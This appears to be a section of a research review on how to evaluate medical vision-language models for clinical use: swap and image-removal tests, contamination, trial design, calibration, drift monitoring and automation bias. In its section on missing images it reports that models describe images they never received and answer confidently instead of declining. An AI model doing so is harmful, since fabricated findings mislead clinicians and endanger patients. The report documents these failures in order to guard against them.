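MedGemma 1.5 changed 53.5% of its answers after the first kind of swap and 23.9% after the second. Its swap score is the difference, 29.6. A perfect reader would score 100, and a model that always gives the same answer would score 0.

The last column of the table gives balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on 1,976 questions that need the image. Always answering "yes" would score 50.

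| Model | Type | Swap score | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | General-purpose | 30.9 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | General-purpose | 22.7 | 61.0 |
| Mistral Small 4 119B | General-purpose | 1.4 | 48.9 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | Medical | 29.6 | 57.4 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Medical | 0.0 | 50.0 |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | Medical, no image | 0.0 | 53.0 |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to everything, which fits its earlier result of exactly 50% on pneumonia. Mistral changed its answers about as often when the finding stayed the same as when it changed. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma 1.5 used the images, but they kept about half of their original answers when the new X-ray made the opposite answer correct.

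These differences did not show up in ordinary accuracy. On the full set of 2,548 questions, the text-only version of MedGemma 27B scored 55.3%, which beat LLaVA-Med and Mistral and was only three points behind MedGemma 1.5. In one part of the set, where every patient had the finding in question, the text-only model scored 91.8% and beat Gemma because it nearly always answered "yes".

Two radiologists who read a balanced set of 200 cases got 86% and 82% right, while the AI systems got between 50% and 73%, so the weak results are not due to X-rays that are impossible to read. The study also repeated the swaps on X-rays from CheXpert, and each model behaved in the same general way.

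### Contamination

A model can also answer a question without interpreting the image if the question was in its training data. This contamination raises its score without improving its skill. If a model has memorised 10% of a test and can answer 60% of the rest, it scores 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%.

General-purpose models risk having trained on test material because most benchmarks are on the web. VQA-RAD's images come from MedPix, an open online collection of medical cases, so a model could have trained on text about a case without training on the benchmark itself. Asadi and colleagues found that when Gemini 3 Pro was tested without images, it scored higher on MedXpertQA and MicroVQA if the prompt named the benchmark. This suggests that the model had learned something about those tests, though not necessarily the answers.

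Many medical VLMs have a different problem, because they were trained on the training portions of the benchmarks. This is normal practice in machine learning and less serious than training on the test questions, but it teaches the model a benchmark's style, its most common answers and any hidden clues. The text-only ReXVQA model shows how much this can raise a score. Contamination can therefore favour either general-purpose or medical models, and nobody can tell which gain more without seeing the training data.

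Researchers can look for memorised text by giving a model the first part of a test question and checking how closely it reproduces the rest. Yao and colleagues used a similar method and found no sign of severe contamination. But a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question, so a negative result is only mildly reassuring.

Image-removal tests catch some memorised questions, because a model can answer them from the text alone. They miss a model that has memorised the image together with its diagnosis, because its score falls without the image, just as it would if the model had been reading the image properly. New, unpublished cases are the best protection against both kinds of memorisation, but they don't protect against clues in the wording. The text-only model had not seen ReXVQA's private questions before, and it still beat the radiologists.

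### Do shortcuts explain the lead of general-purpose models?

Shortcuts probably favour strong language models, which know more medicine and are better at spotting implausible options. On the *JAMA* questions, GPT-5 scored 82.9% without images, while LLaVA-Med scored 22.7% with them. GPT-5's lead on that test is therefore almost no evidence of which model reads images better.

To find out how much of a lead comes from the text, one needs scores with and without images for both models. The lead then splits into two parts:

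lead with images = lead without images + difference in the gain from images

On MMBU's closed questions, Qwen3-VL-32B led MedGemma 1.5 by 0.096 with images but only 0.010 without them, so nearly all of its advantage appeared only when the models were given the images. Its lead over OctoMed was 0.044 with images and 0.050 without them, so OctoMed gained slightly more from the images. Shortcuts could account for the whole 0.050 lead, but so could unreadable replies from OctoMed, which scored below chance without images. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

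The X-ray swaps are more informative. Gemma 4 26B and MedGemma 1.5 had almost the same swap score, so there is no sign that Gemma, the general-purpose model, depended more on text. Gemma led by 10.6 points in ordinary accuracy on the full set and by 6.0 points in balanced accuracy on the questions that need the image. The decrease is hard to interpret because the measures differ, but the 6.0-point lead is too large to attribute to chance.

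The strongest general-purpose models also stayed ahead of the medical ones in Yao and colleagues' filtered test. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.2%, compared with 43.2% for Lingshu-32B, the best medical model, and 31.8% for MedGemma 27B. But Lingshu beat two general-purpose models of similar size, InternVL3.5-38B (40.7%) and Qwen3-VL-32B (32.9%).

A further experiment in that study suggests that GPT-5 probably led because it reasoned better about the findings, rather than because it used a shortcut or read the images better. Yao and colleagues gave some of the models a radiologist's written summary of the images. The reported gains imply that MedGemma 27B rose from about 35% to 76% and GPT-5 from about 46% to 88%. GPT-5 was ahead by about 11 points both times, whereas the summary should have narrowed the gap if GPT-5 had led mainly because it read the images better. Better reasoning is a real advantage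 for a doctor who can describe an image but wants help with the diagnosis.

None of these comparisons paired a medical model with its own base model. Qwen3-VL-32B is not OctoMed's base model, and Gemma 4 26B is both newer and much larger than MedGemma 1.5's base model. Running the removal and swap tests on MedGemma and Gemma 3 4B, or on Lingshu and Qwen2.5-VL, would show whether medical training makes a model rely more on the image or just makes it better at guessing the expected answer to a medical question.

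## What evidence would show that a model is fit for a clinical task?

A hospital needs several pieces of evidence to show that a model is fit for a clinical task, starting with a clear statement of the model's purpose and ending with a trial of clinicians working with and without it. A benchmark score is only a small part of that evidence. In two clinical studies, radiologists who started from AI drafts finished their X-ray reports 15 to 18% faster, and reviewers found no loss of quality. But both studies used models built for X-ray reports, and neither measured whether patients did better.

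An emergency department might use a model to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. A lung collapses when air leaks between it and the chest wall (pneumothorax), and a severe case can kill. A radiologist would read the X-rays the model flags before the others in the queue.

### The intended use and the right answers

The hospital should first write a statement of intended use that names the patients, the users and the decision. Here the model would check every adult's chest X-ray for an unexpected collapsed lung and change only the order in which radiologists read the images. This is much safer than letting the model send patients home, because a radiologist still reads every X-ray it fails to flag. The statement should exclude patients who already have a chest tube, since their doctors know about the collapsed lung.

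A model's performance can change greatly when it is used for a different task. When Kale and Bajwa asked Lingshu-7B yes-or-no questions, it found 67% of collapsed lungs. In *Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation*, Lim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Lingshu write reports instead, and it mentioned none of the nine collapsed lungs in their study. One of these was a large collapse that the four other models described correctly. If Lingshu had detected collapsed lungs at the same 67% rate, it would miss all nine only about once in 20,000 tries. The studies also used different patients, so the change of task may not fully explain the difference.

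The hospital also needs a reference standard, the method used to decide which answer is correct. Lim and colleagues used CT scans from the same day. By that standard, the radiologists' original X-ray reports mentioned seven of the nine collapsed lungs and only 43% of pleural effusions. If the researchers had used those reports as the reference standard, the radiologists would have scored 100% by definition. CT is imperfect too, because it shows small abnormalities that nobody could see on an X-ray, and doctors mostly order it for sicker or more puzzling patients.

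### Choosing a cut-off

A single-task model usually gives a score, and the hospital decides how high the score must be to trigger an alarm. With a VLM, the hospital can use the probability of the token "Yes" or have software search the written report for a collapse. If the probability p is accurate, the best cut-off depends on how bad each kind of mistake is:

flag if p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed case)

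If a missed collapse is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the model should flag every X-ray where the probability of collapse is above 1/50, or 2%. The hospital should set the cut-off on one group of patients and test it on another, because a cut-off tuned to the test cases will look better than it is.

### Why most alarms can be false

Many tests contain equal numbers of sick and healthy patients, but emergency departments do not. The chance that a flagged patient really has the condition depends on its prevalence, the share of all patients who have it:

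chance that a flag is right = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The table shows what happens in 10,000 patients if sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| Prevalence | Patients with a collapsed lung | Found | False alarms | Chance that a flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 50% |
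| 1% | 100 | 90 | 990 | 8% |

The model is equally good in all three rows, but at a prevalence of 1% about 11 of every 12 alarms are false. Radiologists would probably start to ignore the alarms. Specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1% for half of the alarms to be right at that prevalence.

### How many cases are enough

Suppose the model makes no serious mistakes in 300 cases. Its true failure rate, p, could still be above zero. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, and setting this to 5% gives a simple upper limit known as the rule of three:

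p ≈ 3 / n

If a model has no failures in 300 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 1.6% if it fails once.

The 300 cases have to be ones in which the failure could occur. To test for missed collapses, the hospital needs 300 patients with a collapsed lung, which at a prevalence of 1% means about 30,000 X-rays. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within five percentage points takes fewer:

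1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05² ≈ 138 patients with a collapsed lung

Lim and colleagues had only nine positive cases. The radiologists detected seven of them, a sensitivity of 78% with a confidence interval from 40% to 97%.

### Other hospitals and other patients

External validation, or testing on patients, sites or equipment not used to build the model, can reveal failures that an internal test misses. After researchers fine-tuned RETFound on one set of retinal photographs, it identified fewer than 1% of the healthy eyes in another set as healthy. A test that covers many hospitals is not external if the training images came from the same hospitals. For *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 12,396 X-rays from 27 Chinese hospitals and randomly assigned nine-tenths to training and one-tenth to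 testing. Their test shows how well the model works at those 27 hospitals, but other hospitals might use different scanners or write reports differently.

Results for subgroups matter because a model can perform well on average but poorly in some patients. If it finds 92% of collapsed lungs in nine-tenths of patients but only 60% in the rest, its overall sensitivity is still 89%. Lim and colleagues found a similar overall pattern in men and women and in patients above and below 65, which is mildly reassuring. But they compared the general quality of reports, and nine collapsed lungs are far too few to divide into subgroups. Each subgroup needs about 138 positive cases of its own to reach the same precision.

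Some important subgroups depend on how the image was taken rather than on demographics. About half of the X-rays in Lim and colleagues' study were anteroposterior views, which hospitals often use for patients too ill to stand. An evaluation of a model for emergency departments should report results for these views separately.

### Silent running on live cases

Before showing alerts to staff, a hospital can run the model on new X-rays as they arrive while nobody sees the output. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) did this in a US health system with 12 hospitals, in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. Their model, trained on the health system's own data, writes a draft report for any plain X-ray. Another program then searches the draft for mentions of a collapsed lung that needs urgent attention.

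From February to April 2024, the system checked 97,651 X-rays. Only 33 showed the kind of collapse it was meant to catch, one that was unexpected and serious enough for a radiologist to call the patient's doctors. The system flagged 24 of the 33, a sensitivity of 72.7%, and its specificity was 99.9%. With so few cases, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to 85%. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain.

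The system raised 78 alarms, about one a day. Of these, 56 (72%) were useful if any kind of collapsed lung counts, but only 24 (31%) were if the case must meet the full definition. High specificity was essential, because at a specificity of 99.0% the system would have raised about 976 false alarms, or 12 a day.

The alerts were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, compared with 24.5 minutes for radiologists' calls. In one case, the emergency department sent home a patient with a large collapse that the first reader had missed, then called the patient back six hours later. In another, staff noticed a collapse 11 hours after the X-ray, when the patient's oxygen level suddenly fell. Alerts might have helped both patients, but because the model ran silently, the study can't show whether busy staff would have acted on them. Huang and colleagues also used radiologists' final reports as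 the reference standard, so a collapse that both the radiologist and the model missed would count as a correct "no".

### Radiologists with and without AI drafts

The last step is a prospective trial, which follows new patients from the start. For the collapsed-lung model, a hospital could switch the alerts on for randomly chosen patients and compare them with the other patients on waiting time for treatment, missed collapses and unnecessary procedures. Most of the clinical evidence on generative VLMs concerns draft reports instead.

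Huang and colleagues compared 11,980 X-rays that radiologists reported with an AI draft against 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported before they had the model. Average reporting time fell by 29 seconds, from 189 to 160, with a margin of error of about 22 seconds on the difference. Reviewers rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had used a draft, and found no significant difference in accuracy. Radiologists later corrected 17 of the reports made with drafts and 16 of the earlier ones.

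A control group of radiologists who did not use the model showed no change in speed, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised. Radiologists chose when to use the draft, and they may have chosen easier X-rays.

Bai and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, a general-purpose model with one billion parameters, on chest X-rays and randomly assigned 20 radiologists to work with or without its drafts. For each of 296 patients at three Chinese hospitals, one junior radiologist from each group wrote a report. Five experienced radiologists rated the reports written with AI drafts 4.36 out of 5 on average, and the others 4.12. Reports took an average of 121 seconds with the drafts and 148 seconds without them.

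The radiologists with AI also diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of patients, compared with 36.1% for those without it. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts made junior radiologists more confident. Some of the extra diagnoses may be correct, and others may be mistakes copied from the drafts. The study had no independent reference standard, such as CT, to show which were correct. It also excluded poor-quality images and patients who had earlier X-rays for comparison, so everyday work could be harder.

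The tests on older X-rays compared a medically trained model with its own base model and with GPT-4o. The trained model's reports scored 3.22 out of 5, while the base model's scored 1.57 and GPT-4o's scored 1.70. Medical training clearly helped, but part of the gain may come from style, because the trained model had learned to write like the hospitals' own radiologists. Reviewers could easily recognise the other two models' reports, so they may not have judged them impartially.

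Other studies also report faster work. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which AI drafts cut reading time from 34.2 to 19.8 seconds and improved sensitivity for several findings. One of that study's researchers worked for the model's developer. In another study in the review, of 18,680 chest X-rays, AI saved time only on X-rays it classified as normal. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a study at Mass General Brigham in Boston in which reading time fell by about a quarter, and radiologists accepted more of the drafts as the study went on. They may have learned to use the drafts well, or begun to check them less carefully.

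Research is now moving on to CT. *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* registers a trial in which radiologists report complex chest scans both with and without an AI draft. On 30 November 2026, Aidoc announced a review of more than 20,000 CT and X-ray cases, according to Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026). The reviewers did not know which reports had used Aidoc's drafts, which is a good design, but the developer itself released the results.

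### How AI reports compare with radiologists' reports

Lim and colleagues compared reports by five medical VLMs with the original radiologists' reports for 478 emergency patients. Three chest radiologists rated all the reports without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows how often a report contained an unacceptable and clinically significant miss, how often it was acceptable with at most minor changes, and how often it included something the image could not have shown, such as a comparison with an earlier X-ray.

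| Report writer | Serious miss (%) | Acceptable (%) | Unsupported content (%) | Collapsed lungs found (of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9 | 74.3 | 0.1 | 7 |
| AIRead | 5.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 | 7 |
| MedGemma | 16.8 | 71.4 | 5.4 | 2 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5 | 65.6 | 17.4 | 5 |
| MedVersa | 25.9 | 63.7 | 12.3 | 4 |
| Lingshu | 43.0 | 41.1 | 11.0 | 0 |

AIRead, a commercial model, beat the radiologists on both main measures. However, one of the researchers is affiliated with its maker, and a doctors' strike increased the radiologists' workload during part of the study. The radiologists also wrote reports with a median length of only five words, and may have left out findings they saw but thought unimportant.

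Good overall quality is not enough to show that a model is fit for a specific task. MedGemma's reports were almost as acceptable as the radiologists', but they mentioned only two of the nine collapsed lungs and reported nine that did not exist. Clear writing did not indicate accuracy either, since Lingshu had the most serious misses and one of the highest clarity ratings.

In two other evaluations, reviewers found AI reports acceptable less often than radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (2026) describes a large chest X-ray study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of AI reports and 73.3% of radiologists' reports. The AI reports had slightly more false positives (11.3% compared with 9.7%) and false negatives (18.5% compared with 17.8%). In an independent evaluation cited in the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical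 Report*, 113 participants rated reports on 117 cases. They found reports from the earlier Harrison.Rad 1 acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

General-purpose models have had more trouble with deliberately difficult cases. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five models on 50 difficult images in August 2025. The radiologists scored 83% and the trainees 45%, while GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%. By November, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through its API (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*).

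Gemini may only have matched the trainees, not outperformed them. The trainees' overall score was reported as 45%, but their published scores of 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, if correct, would make it about 56%.

### Extra checks for models that take prompts

A single-task model has no prompt and normally gives the same output for the same image. A promptable model needs more checks, because its answer can depend on the prompt's wording, the settings and sometimes chance.

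The hospital should test the exact prompt, settings, image preparation and model version it will use, and then keep them fixed. MedGemma's accuracy on pneumonia ranged from 0 to 75% depending on the wording of the question. A hospital can keep the same version of a downloadable model such as MedGemma for as long as it likes, but if a model runs on the developer's servers, the hospital depends on the developer to keep that version available.

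Repeated runs show how much a model's answers vary. Gemini 3 Pro's three runs on RadLE scored 29.5, 26 and 30 out of 50, a spread of eight percentage points. The hospital should also check whether individual patients get the same answer each time, because two runs can have the same score but different mistakes. Consistency alone is not enough, because a model that calls every lung normal is also consistent.

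If staff will see the model's confidence, or if the cut-off depends on it, the model must be well calibrated. Among cases where it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should turn out to be positive. A common measure sorts the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in group) × |accuracy in group − average confidence in group|

*Separating Capability from Confidence* (2026) tested the small general-purpose model Qwen3-VL-2B on SLAKE. The model was right 44.3% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.539. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 98%. Training that also rewarded accurate confidence cut the calibration error to 0.150 and raised accuracy to 60.8%.

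Calibration can fail when a model is used on a new group of patients. Suppose a model is well calibrated on a test in which half the patients have a collapsed lung, and it gives one patient a 90% probability of having one, or odds of 9 to 1. In a department where only 1% of patients have a collapsed lung, the odds before the X-ray are 1 to 99 rather than even. The same evidence then gives odds of 9 to 99, or a probability of about 8%. So someone has to check the model's calibration on local patients and correct it if necessary.

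A single confidence score for a whole report may be too vague to be useful. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to score its confidence in each sentence, so that a radiologist can concentrate on the doubtful ones.

The model should also be able to decline to answer. The first version of RadLE did not test this, because its prompt told the models to give a diagnosis without expressing uncertainty. RadLE 2.0 has 200 cases and lets the models answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. That answer scores zero, a confident right answer earns points and a confident wrong one loses the same number. If the chance of being right is p and k points are at stake, the expected score is

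pk − (1 − p)k = (2p − 1)k

so a guess pays only if it has a better than even chance of being right. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and Claude Fable 5 did best among the 16 models with 758. Gemini 3 Pro gave the most right answers of any model, nearly as many as the radiologists, but did not lead on this measure. When a hospital tests a model that can decline, it needs to know both how often the model answers and how often those answers are right.

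Finally, the hospital should test the model with the image removed and with altered inputs, such as another patient's X-ray or a misleading clinical history, to check that its answers depend on the right image.

Medical VLMs need all of these checks as much as general-purpose ones do, because they also take prompts. The Decoder reports that in RadLE 2.0, medical models and models with downloadable weights tried to answer nearly every case and were often confidently wrong. Single-task models don't need the tests of prompt wording, but they still need a fixed version, calibration if anyone relies on their scores, and tests with poor or unusual images.

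### What studies should report

A hospital can judge a study only if the researchers describe what they tested. *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist of 19 main items, divided into 50 subitems. Every study should report 14 of the main items and 32 of the subitems, while the rest apply only to certain study types and tasks.

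Several items address problems that make VLM studies hard to compare. Researchers should report the model's name and version, the prompts and how they chose them, and settings such as the maximum answer length. For models without public weights, they should also give the date they ran the tests, because the developer may later change the model. They should explain any cut-offs, give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the training and test data, describe the people who judged the answers, and report how often those people agreed. If a study evaluates a model for a particular use, they should specify its intended users and how much human oversight it will have.

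The checklist is for language models, and none of its items deals specifically with images. A VLM study should therefore also report the image format and resolution, how the researchers chose slices from a scan, and whether the model did worse without the image. Other guidelines cover some of these details. Huang and colleagues followed CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging, and Bai and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI, which is for clinical trials. Following a checklist makes a study easier to judge, but it doesn't improve the model or enlarge the sample.

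### Should hospitals wait for trials?

GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that some researchers want standard tests, based on real clinical tasks, before hospitals deploy advanced medical AI. The pneumonia result supports also running trials with clinicians, because testing the model alone could not have shown that junior radiologists would diagnose pneumonia so much more often when they had its drafts.

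By the time a trial is published, nobody may be using the model it tested. Gallifant and colleagues warn that language models develop faster than journals can publish and regulators can give guidance. The best score by a general-purpose model on RadLE rose from 30% to over 50% in about three months. Huang and colleagues collected their last data in April 2024 and published in June 2025. They found 33 urgent collapsed lungs in about 80 days. At that rate, all 12 hospitals together would need about 11 months to collect the 138 cases required for a reasonably precise estimate of sensitivity.

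Waiting can also harm patients. Bai and colleagues cite figures of 1.9 radiologists per million people in low-income countries and 97.9 in high-income ones. Where no radiologist is available, it may be fair to compare an imperfect model with no expert reading at all. A trial is even more valuable there, because nobody can catch the model's mistakes.

The two sides are easier to reconcile if the hospital does not have to start over with each new version. A trial tests how radiologists work with a model as well as the model itself, so some of what it shows about their use of alerts or drafts should still hold after an update. The hospital could run the old and new versions on the same private set of X-rays and have experts check only the cases where the outputs differ. If the outputs differed on 2% of 30,000 X-rays, the experts would check 600. The new version could then run silently on live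 cases before replacing the old one. A new trial would be necessary if the intended use changed, or if the new version made different kinds of mistakes that radiologists might not notice.

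## What can go wrong when a clinic relies on a general-purpose model?

A model that did well in testing can still cause harm in daily use. It may describe an image it never received, change when its supplier updates it, answer differently when someone rewords the question, or guess when it should decline. Doctors also sometimes accept a wrong answer from AI when they would have been right without it, and this hazard has the best experimental evidence. Medical VLMs share most of these problems, but a clinic has less control over some of them when it uses a general-purpose model over the internet.

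### Missing images

Asadi and colleagues found that general-purpose models often describe images they were never given. This could happen in a clinic if an upload timed out and the software sent the model only the question. The doctor would get a fluent report that didn't show the image was missing. If one upload in 1,000 failed at a hospital that handles 50,000 images a year, the model would receive 50 questions a year without images.

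A CT scan can also arrive incomplete. If the model receives only 60 of 85 slices, it can still describe them, but a tumour may be on one of the missing 25.

Ordinary software can prevent this more reliably than the model can. It should block any question that lacks an image, count the slices, and show the doctor the image that the model received. It should also compare the patient number in the image file with the one in the request, because an intact X-ray of the wrong patient would pass the other checks.

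### When the supplier changes the model

When a hospital uses a model over the internet, the supplier can replace the model while the address the hospital sends images to stays the same. The supplier can also change how it shrinks images, which hidden instructions it adds to the prompt, or which questions the model refuses. Some suppliers offer fixed versions but eventually retire them.

A newer version of a model can be worse at a particular task, as MedGemma 1.5 was on MMBU's closed questions about outlined regions. A hospital can keep using the original MedGemma, but it would lose access to a model that runs on a supplier's computers if the supplier withdrew it.

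To detect a change, the hospital can send the same private set of images every night and compare the answers with earlier ones. If an update changes the answer for 5% of images, the chance that a set of 60 shows no change at all is

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.05

so 60 images would reveal the update about 95% of the time. The hospital first needs to know how often answers vary without any update, because some settings make a model's output partly random. It also needs a plan for the day the model disappears, such as a tested replacement or a return to reading without AI.

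### Monitoring live cases

The hospital can also track how many X-rays the model flags each day, which needs no expert labels. If the model reads n X-rays a day and normally flags a share p of them, the daily number varies by chance with a standard deviation of

√(n × p × (1 − p))

If a model usually flags 10% of X-rays, a hospital would expect about 50 flags in a batch of 500, with a standard deviation of about 6.7. Fewer than 30 flags or more than 70 would be a good reason to investigate. The cause could be a model update, a new scanner or a real outbreak of disease.

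Missed cases are much harder to monitor. If the collapsed-lung model had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and 1% of patients had a collapse, only about one in 890 unflagged X-rays would contain a missed collapse. An expert who rechecked 300 random unflagged X-rays would have a 29% chance of finding any. Comparing the model's answers with radiologists' final reports takes less work, but it can't reveal a collapse that both the model and the radiologist missed. Such cases may become more common if radiologists come to rely on the model.

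Image quality can also change. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment in which 20 operators used an AI ultrasound tool to scan the same five patients. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100%, depending on the operator. It did not improve the operators' decisions about biopsies, which were 69.8% correct before they saw its output and 69.2% after. Five patients are too few to give a reliable average, but the experiment shows why a hospital should monitor results separately for different staff and equipment.

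### Questions that staff word differently

MedGemma's answers about pneumonia varied greatly with the wording of the question, so testing one wording helps only if staff keep using it. In a chat window, a doctor may type "rule out pneumonia" one day and "pneumonia?" the next, and earlier messages in the conversation can also affect the answer. Doctors may also mention what they suspect, and Buckley and Manrai found that this can mislead the model if they are wrong.

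A safer design has a button that sends a fixed, tested prompt. The model can first assess the image without the doctor's suspected diagnosis in the prompt, then assess it again with the patient's history. Fixed prompts give up some of the flexibility that makes a VLM attractive, so a clinic might require them for detecting disease and allow free questions for less risky tasks, such as explaining a term.

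### Guessing instead of declining

Most benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know", so developers have little reason to teach a model to say it. In RadLE 2.0, which penalised wrong answers, some models still tried to answer nearly every case.

An obvious remedy is selective prediction, in which the AI withholds an answer when its confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians using ordinary AI with others whose AI could abstain. Abstention reduced the harm from wrong AI output overall, but clinicians missed more real problems (false negatives).

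When a model declines to assess an image, doctors may assume the patient is healthy, even though the patient may be more likely to be sick. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the model declines to assess 200 patients, 50 of whom are sick. Then 25% of the patients it declined to assess are sick, compared with about 6% of the rest. The screen should therefore clearly say that the model did not assess the image, and the software should send the case to a radiologist.

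### Doctors who accept wrong answers

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size and persistence of this bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable users are.

The largest effect comes from an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right rating.

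| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right (%) | Suggestion wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. But few hospitals would use a system that makes mistakes in 30% of cases, and the total harm depends on how often the AI is wrong:

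loss in accuracy = share of wrong suggestions × drop in accuracy when a suggestion is wrong

If 30% of suggestions were wrong, the loss for inexperienced radiologists would be about 18 percentage points (0.30 × 59.9). If only 2.3% were wrong, the loss would be 1.4 points, although people might check such a reliable system less carefully.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a more realistic trial, in which eight pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without a specialised AI model, at least four weeks apart. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 93 of those 120. Without AI, they were also wrong in 81 of the 93 but right in the other 12. The AI also helped pathologists correct 477 wrong diagnoses, so its overall effect was positive.

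However, those 12 changes are a large share of the diagnoses the pathologists had right on their own. When the AI was wrong, they had also been wrong in at least 81 of the 120 readings, so they had been right in at most 39. They therefore switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong answer at least 31% of the time. Some of the 12 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, since pathologists can reach a different diagnosis when they read the same case again.

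In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 experiment, people interpreted X-rays before and after seeing the AI's yes-or-no decision and a heatmap of suspicious areas. Accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. Among students, it rose by 13.0 and fell by 9.6. If a is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the students' average change is

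13.0a − 9.6(1 − a)

which is positive whenever a is above 42%. By this measure, AI that was wrong more than half the time could still appear to help. The students' overall accuracy did rise, by 4.4 points, but it fell by 3.4 points on X-rays that showed disease. Their improvement came entirely from healthy patients.

Time pressure may worsen automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found clear-cut automation bias about 7% of the time. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, but people followed wrong AI output more closely when they had less time. The researchers caution that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect on frequency.

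Inexperienced doctors often stand to gain and lose the most from AI. But *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* argues that experience alone is not enough protection, partly because emergency medicine specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases when they had AI. If specialists depend that much on correct alerts, a missing alert could affect them too.

A doctor can become more confident in an assessment without looking at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Some changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence, it was mainly because they trusted the AI more than their own first judgement.

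These experiments used specialised or simulated AI. General-purpose VLMs could have a stronger effect, because fluent writing can sound more certain than it should. *Augmentation or erosion?* raises this possibility but found no study that tested it directly. Bai and colleagues' trial of VLM drafts can't answer the question, because nobody knows how many of the extra pneumonia diagnoses were wrong.

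One safeguard is to have doctors record their own opinion before they see the AI's. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the doctor's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then looking for cases where the doctor changed a right answer to a wrong one, as well as the reverse. This takes time, and it doesn't suit AI-drafted reports, which save time because the radiologist doesn't start from nothing. A hospital could use the method on just a sample of cases.

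Staff could also practise on cases with known AI mistakes. To study automation bias in the detection of brain aneurysms, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without commercial AI software. The software had raised at least one false alarm in half of the scans. A hospital could use a similar set to find out which of its staff the AI misleads, and on what kinds of case.

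### Three ways to set up a system

A clinic can use a general-purpose model over the internet, run a medical model with downloadable weights on its own computers, or have a general-purpose model call specialist tools.

| | General-purpose model over the internet | Medical model on site | General-purpose model with specialist tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | The supplier decides when versions change or end | The hospital can keep one version and fine-tune it | The hospital chooses the tools, but each may change separately |
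| Privacy | Images go to the supplier | Images can stay in the hospital | Depends on where the model and each tool run |
| Cost | Little to start with, then a charge for each use | Computers and technical staff | Several products and the work of connecting them |
| Monitoring | The hospital sees the answers but cannot inspect the model | The hospital can log and inspect everything, but has to do the work | The hospital must check each tool and the final answer |

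Spichak reports that many hospitals are introducing chatbots built on general-purpose models, which suppliers advertise as complying with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Compliance concerns how the supplier handles patients' data, so it is not evidence that the chatbot's answers are correct.
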